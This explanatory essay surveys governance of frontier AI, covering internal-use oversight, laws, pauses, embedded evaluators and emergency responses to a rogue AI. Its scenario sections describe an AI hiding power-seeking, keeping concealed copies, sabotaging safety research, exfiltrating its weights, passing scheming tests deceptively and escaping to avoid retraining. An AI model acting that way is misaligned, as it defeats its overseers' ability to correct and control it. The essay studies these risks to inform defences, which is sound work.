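Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, thought research was unlikely to slow down but suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would reduce misuse and leave fewer copies for thieves to steal. It would not slow improvement inside the company, and it would prevent outside researchers from studying the newest models.

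### Oversight of internal use

Stix and colleagues wrote their report because they could find almost no governance of internal deployment, which they define as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Most of the team worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Their two main scenarios are an AI system gaining power and a few people gaining power.

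The first scenario begins when a company gives a system the broad task of improving AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, and the staff respond by giving it harder tasks and more freedom. But ethics reviews, legal questions and arguments about its objectives slow it down. Each time it gets around a rule or secures extra resources, the research goes better, which reinforces the habit. In the extreme case, it comes to seek power for its own sake and hides this from the staff. It might keep concealed copies of itself, sabotage safety research that threatens it, or study how to get its weights out of the company. By the time anyone notices, millions of copies may be at work throughout the company and its partners.

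The system in this scenario might escape after it improves, which would make the order improve-first, or it might never escape. In either case, the same oversight would have to catch it during the months when it seems to be doing its job very well.

Faster progress makes it harder to examine each AI system before its successor arrives. Stix and colleagues give the example of a company whose algorithms become three times as efficient every year. An AI system raises the yearly gain to nine times, so the company makes a normal year's progress in six months (since 9^½ = 3). Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the rate. Tripling it would make the algorithms 27 times as efficient every year.

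In the second scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next system and gradually start using it for their own purposes. In the worst case, they use it to take power from an elected government. This scenario does not require the AI to be misaligned.

Stix and colleagues propose several layers of protection. A company would test a new system for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) before using it internally. Written rules would determine which employees and which other AI systems could use it, and for what. The company might limit how much critical code the system could write on its own. An oversight board, possibly made up of outsiders or government officials, would decide whether to allow internal use. Cleared staff and government agencies would receive a report on the system before anyone started using it,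 and the company would prepare emergency plans with the government.

This is the main defence in the improve-first order, and almost the only one if the system never escapes. In the escape-first order, it might catch a system that is preparing to escape, but it has no effect on a copy that has already escaped. The weakest part is the test for scheming, because a scheming system has a strong incentive to pass it. Stix and colleagues accept this, and expect that companies will eventually have to show that their safeguards would work even if a scheming system had passed the tests. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee has fairly good evidence against Agent-4 and still splits six to four, so a board also needs to decide in advance what evidence would be enough.

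Oversight has to continue wherever the company's customers use the system. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that governments should treat the AI models they use for sensitive work as possible insider threats. American agencies already have programmes for employees who might leak secrets or sabotage systems, but most of the rules define an insider as a person. The memo recommends testing models in the settings where they will work, monitoring them continuously and having a procedure for withdrawing their access. It concedes that models that behave badly in adversarial tests may not do so in real use. A procedure for withdrawing access would matter late in a story like *AI 2027*, when Agent-5 is advising officials and has no need to escape.

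### What the law and company policies require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use. The largest developers must publish a framework that addresses catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of how they assess those risks. But the law mainly requires disclosure. Developers set their own thresholds, and the law gives no official the power to forbid internal use of a model. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, though they must also report some cases in which a model deceives them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

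How much effect these frameworks have depends on whether companies take them seriously. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own safety policy, and takes this as a sign that a company will write one document to satisfy the law and follow another.

In Europe, companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have to assess the risk of losing control of a model and protect its weights from both thieves and the model itself. A draft that Stix and colleagues cite also treated the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. However, the Act is mostly about models that companies place on the European market, so it is less clear how it applies to a model that a company keeps for its own research. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts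 from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could be read to include internal use. Regulators could use that reading to argue that the rules cover internal models, but a company could dispute it.

Company policies deal with the improvement step more directly. Anthropic's threshold is the doubling in the pace of progress that METR and Cotra assessed in November. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the higher level when it can fully automate AI research, or when a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. At that point OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate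 safeguards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework similarly distinguishes a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress from one that could replace any Google team working to improve AI. For these abilities, the company also reviews safety before large internal deployments.

All of these thresholds measure how much research AI can do or how quickly the research goes. A model could influence its successor's goals well before the pace of research has doubled, and none of the thresholds measures that influence. Each company also decides for itself whether it has crossed its own threshold.

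### Pauses and waiting periods

A pause acts on improvement. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress and gave two reasons. The first fits the improve-first order: AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, which happens inside companies. The second fits the escape-first order. After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could escape and take over the internet with a persistent botnet.

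Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to align and protect their models, and outsiders to confirm that they had done so, but he was not asking for a halt to training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, whereas in 2023 models had been too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

Both leading American companies have since held back some training. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agent got online in September. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if its security and alignment work is not ready. This postpones the most expensive way of improving a system, but smaller research projects continue, so some cheaper ways remain open.

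A pause stops AI systems from improving inside a company because a large training run needs a data centre and people who can decline to start it. Nobody can make that decision for an escaped system, which runs on machines whose owners may not know it is there and is not bound by any agreement. It can go on improving while the companies wait, so a long pause also needs checks on computing outside them.

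A pause has better effects before an escape. In the improve-first order, it can keep the system below the level at which it could break out, and it gives the developer time to strengthen security. If the system would never leave, a pause stops it from becoming more capable but leaves it with the access it already has. Staff might also come to trust it more during a few quiet months.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed a rule for AI systems that build their successors. A company that trained a much more capable frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. Anthropic is voluntarily trying out a 14-day version. If each model has to help build the next, the wait limits how many generations can be completed in a year. Even if training took no time, the limit would be at most about four with a 90-day wait, six with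 a 60-day wait and 26 with a 14-day wait. Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October, so a 14-day wait would hardly have slowed it down, but it would have given people a useful two weeks to examine each model before it helped build the next.

Both the legal proposal and Anthropic's trial make an exception for safety work, as NTV reports. The exception is reasonable, since a new model may be very good at finding security flaws. But it could also let a model use alignment research to make its successor loyal to itself, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. A waiting period would be safer if the new model could help find problems but had no part in deciding how to train the next one.

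### Evaluators inside the company

The first step in Amodei's September plan was to give outside evaluators ongoing access to each frontier company, much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the commitment as permanent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same for his company, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

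Evaluators of this kind could notice improvement inside a company when almost no other outsider could, and could confirm that a paused training run had stopped. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic covered one period, while a permanent team could compare one month with the next and ask why a model had suddenly received more authority.

By late November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but thezvi concluded that the companies were not giving them everything an employee would see. Full access is difficult even for a company with no wrongdoing to hide, because it has trade secrets to protect. Limited access matters because the evidence that a system is steering its own development might well be in the training data and research plans that a company most wants to keep private.

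Evaluators also need someone who can act on their findings. According to Mynavi News, Amodei's proposed legislation would let the authorities block a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. SB 53 doesn't give them that power. Some critics wanted to go further. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar argued for banning AI that is too powerful for people to control, and he has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. An effective ban would take effect before both escape and improvement, whichever came first, because nobody would build the system. It would have to apply in every country able to train one, and Amodei's main objection to stopping is that authoritarian states would continue.

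### After an escape

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, considered what the United States could do if a catastrophic AI had already spread around the world. He looked only at technical measures that one country might carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach.

The most violent intervention is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then the result would be uncertain, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse and large data centres may be especially well shielded. The power grid is more vulnerable,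 but people need it at least as much as the AI does. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate with nuclear weapons.

A second option is to shut down the internet. The United States might do this by disrupting the systems that direct traffic or look up addresses, or by physically disconnecting major exchange points and undersea cables. But most of the biggest network companies are probably outside the country, and the internet has many alternative routes. A shutdown would also badly harm hospitals, banks and emergency services. Even if it worked, it would only contain the AI, and people would have to find the remaining copies without the internet to help them coordinate.

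Vermeer's third option is to send other AI programs after the rogue one. Some, which he calls digital vermin, would multiply and use up the computing power it needs. Others would hunt down and delete its copies. These hunters could use whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to take whatever machines it can find. But a hunter that people keep under tight control may be too limited to defeat the rogue system, and one with more freedom could become a second rogue AI. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other options, though nobody has built them.

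Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, so preventing a crisis is essential and countries should plan together before one happens. This is most persuasive for the improve-first order, in which a far more capable system escapes and could probably find a way around each measure. It is less persuasive for an early escape, because a system with modest abilities and a few hundred rented machines would not justify a global shutdown, and the police, cloud companies and banks could do a lot against it with ordinary methods. Vermeer's options therefore make sense only in a fairly narrow range of cases, where the AI is dangerous enough to justify enormous damage but not capable enough to survive it.

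He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. Cutting the power is the obvious emergency response to a system that never leaves its data centre, and it is cheap and effective if done early. But it is hard to get someone to give the order while the system is still making money and the evidence against it is disputed. Later, a government that depends on the system may find the order almost impossible to give.

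Responders also need to know who or what is behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials during a global cyberattack. They did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second round, set about a week later. Identifying the attacker emerged as a central need because the international response depended on it. The real attack on Hugging Face raised the same problem on a small scale, since OpenAI took days to realise that the agents were its own. Companies could shorten that delay by keeping better records of what their agents do, and governments could agree in advance on whom to call.

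### When one defence weakens another

Strong protection against escape can make a takeover from inside easier. If a company moves its best models to a few restricted clusters and lets only a small team use them, thieves have fewer targets and a model has fewer ways out, but fewer people can see what the model is doing. Stix and colleagues think limiting access reduces some risks but warn that it can also reduce accountability. Their scenario of an executive with a private AI system begins with this kind of restriction. Anthropic has already started to require restricted clusters for its most sensitive training and inference.

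They reply that a company can keep secrets from thieves and competitors without keeping them from everyone. Under their proposal, "targeted transparency", cleared employees and selected government agencies would receive test results, safety plans and details of how the company uses its systems. The agencies could veto some decisions. The public would get only a general outline, partly to keep rival companies from racing to match what they read.

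This reply works well for weight security. An inspector can read test results without a copy of the weights, so better oversight need not create another way for the weights to get out. The reply works less well against the concentration of power, because the arrangement depends on a few officials having the expertise to understand what they see and the independence to object. Stix and colleagues also suggest that governments could offer energy and better security in return for information. That might persuade companies to cooperate, but it would give the government a stake in the systems it was supposed to restrain. Embedded evaluators who answer to neither side would help, provided they can see what employees see.

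Measures that guard against a system improving first can also worsen the risk of escape. Publishing a model's weights lets thousands of researchers examine it and keeps any one company from monopolising it, but nobody can then recall it. Threatening to retrain or replace a system protects people if the system stays, but may give it a reason to escape early. It is therefore safer to strengthen weight security before starting a pause or a long series of tests, which supports Anthropic's decision to use its delay partly for that purpose.

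The table shows where each intervention takes effect. A system that escapes first still has to improve afterward, while one that improves first is already much more capable when it escapes.

| Intervention | Escape-first | Improve-first | Improvement without escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security and limits on outgoing data | Decisive before the escape; no effect afterwards | Weaker, since the system may outwit or even run the defences | None, apart from controls on unauthorised training |
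| Customer checks at cloud companies | Slow the system's growth outside | Limit the number of outside copies; the main gain has already happened | None |
| Chip tracking | Helps investigators find large clusters | Same, but too late for the main gain | Little, if better software drives the improvement |
| Tests before public release | Decisive if people would otherwise publish the weights; little use against self-exfiltration | Usually too late | Too late, or never take place |
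| Oversight of internal use | May catch preparations to leave | Main defence, during the improvement | Main defence, and has to continue wherever customers use the system |
| Pauses and waiting periods | Give time to improve security before an escape; do not bind the system afterwards | Can keep the system below the level it needs to get out | Stop or slow the gain, but leave existing access in place |
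| Embedded outside evaluators | Can check security before an escape; cannot see the system afterwards | Can notice the improvement and verify a pause | Among the few outsiders who could notice |
| Emergency response | Ordinary policing and shutdowns may work while the system is weak | Global measures are very costly and probably unreliable | Cutting the power works if someone gives the order early |
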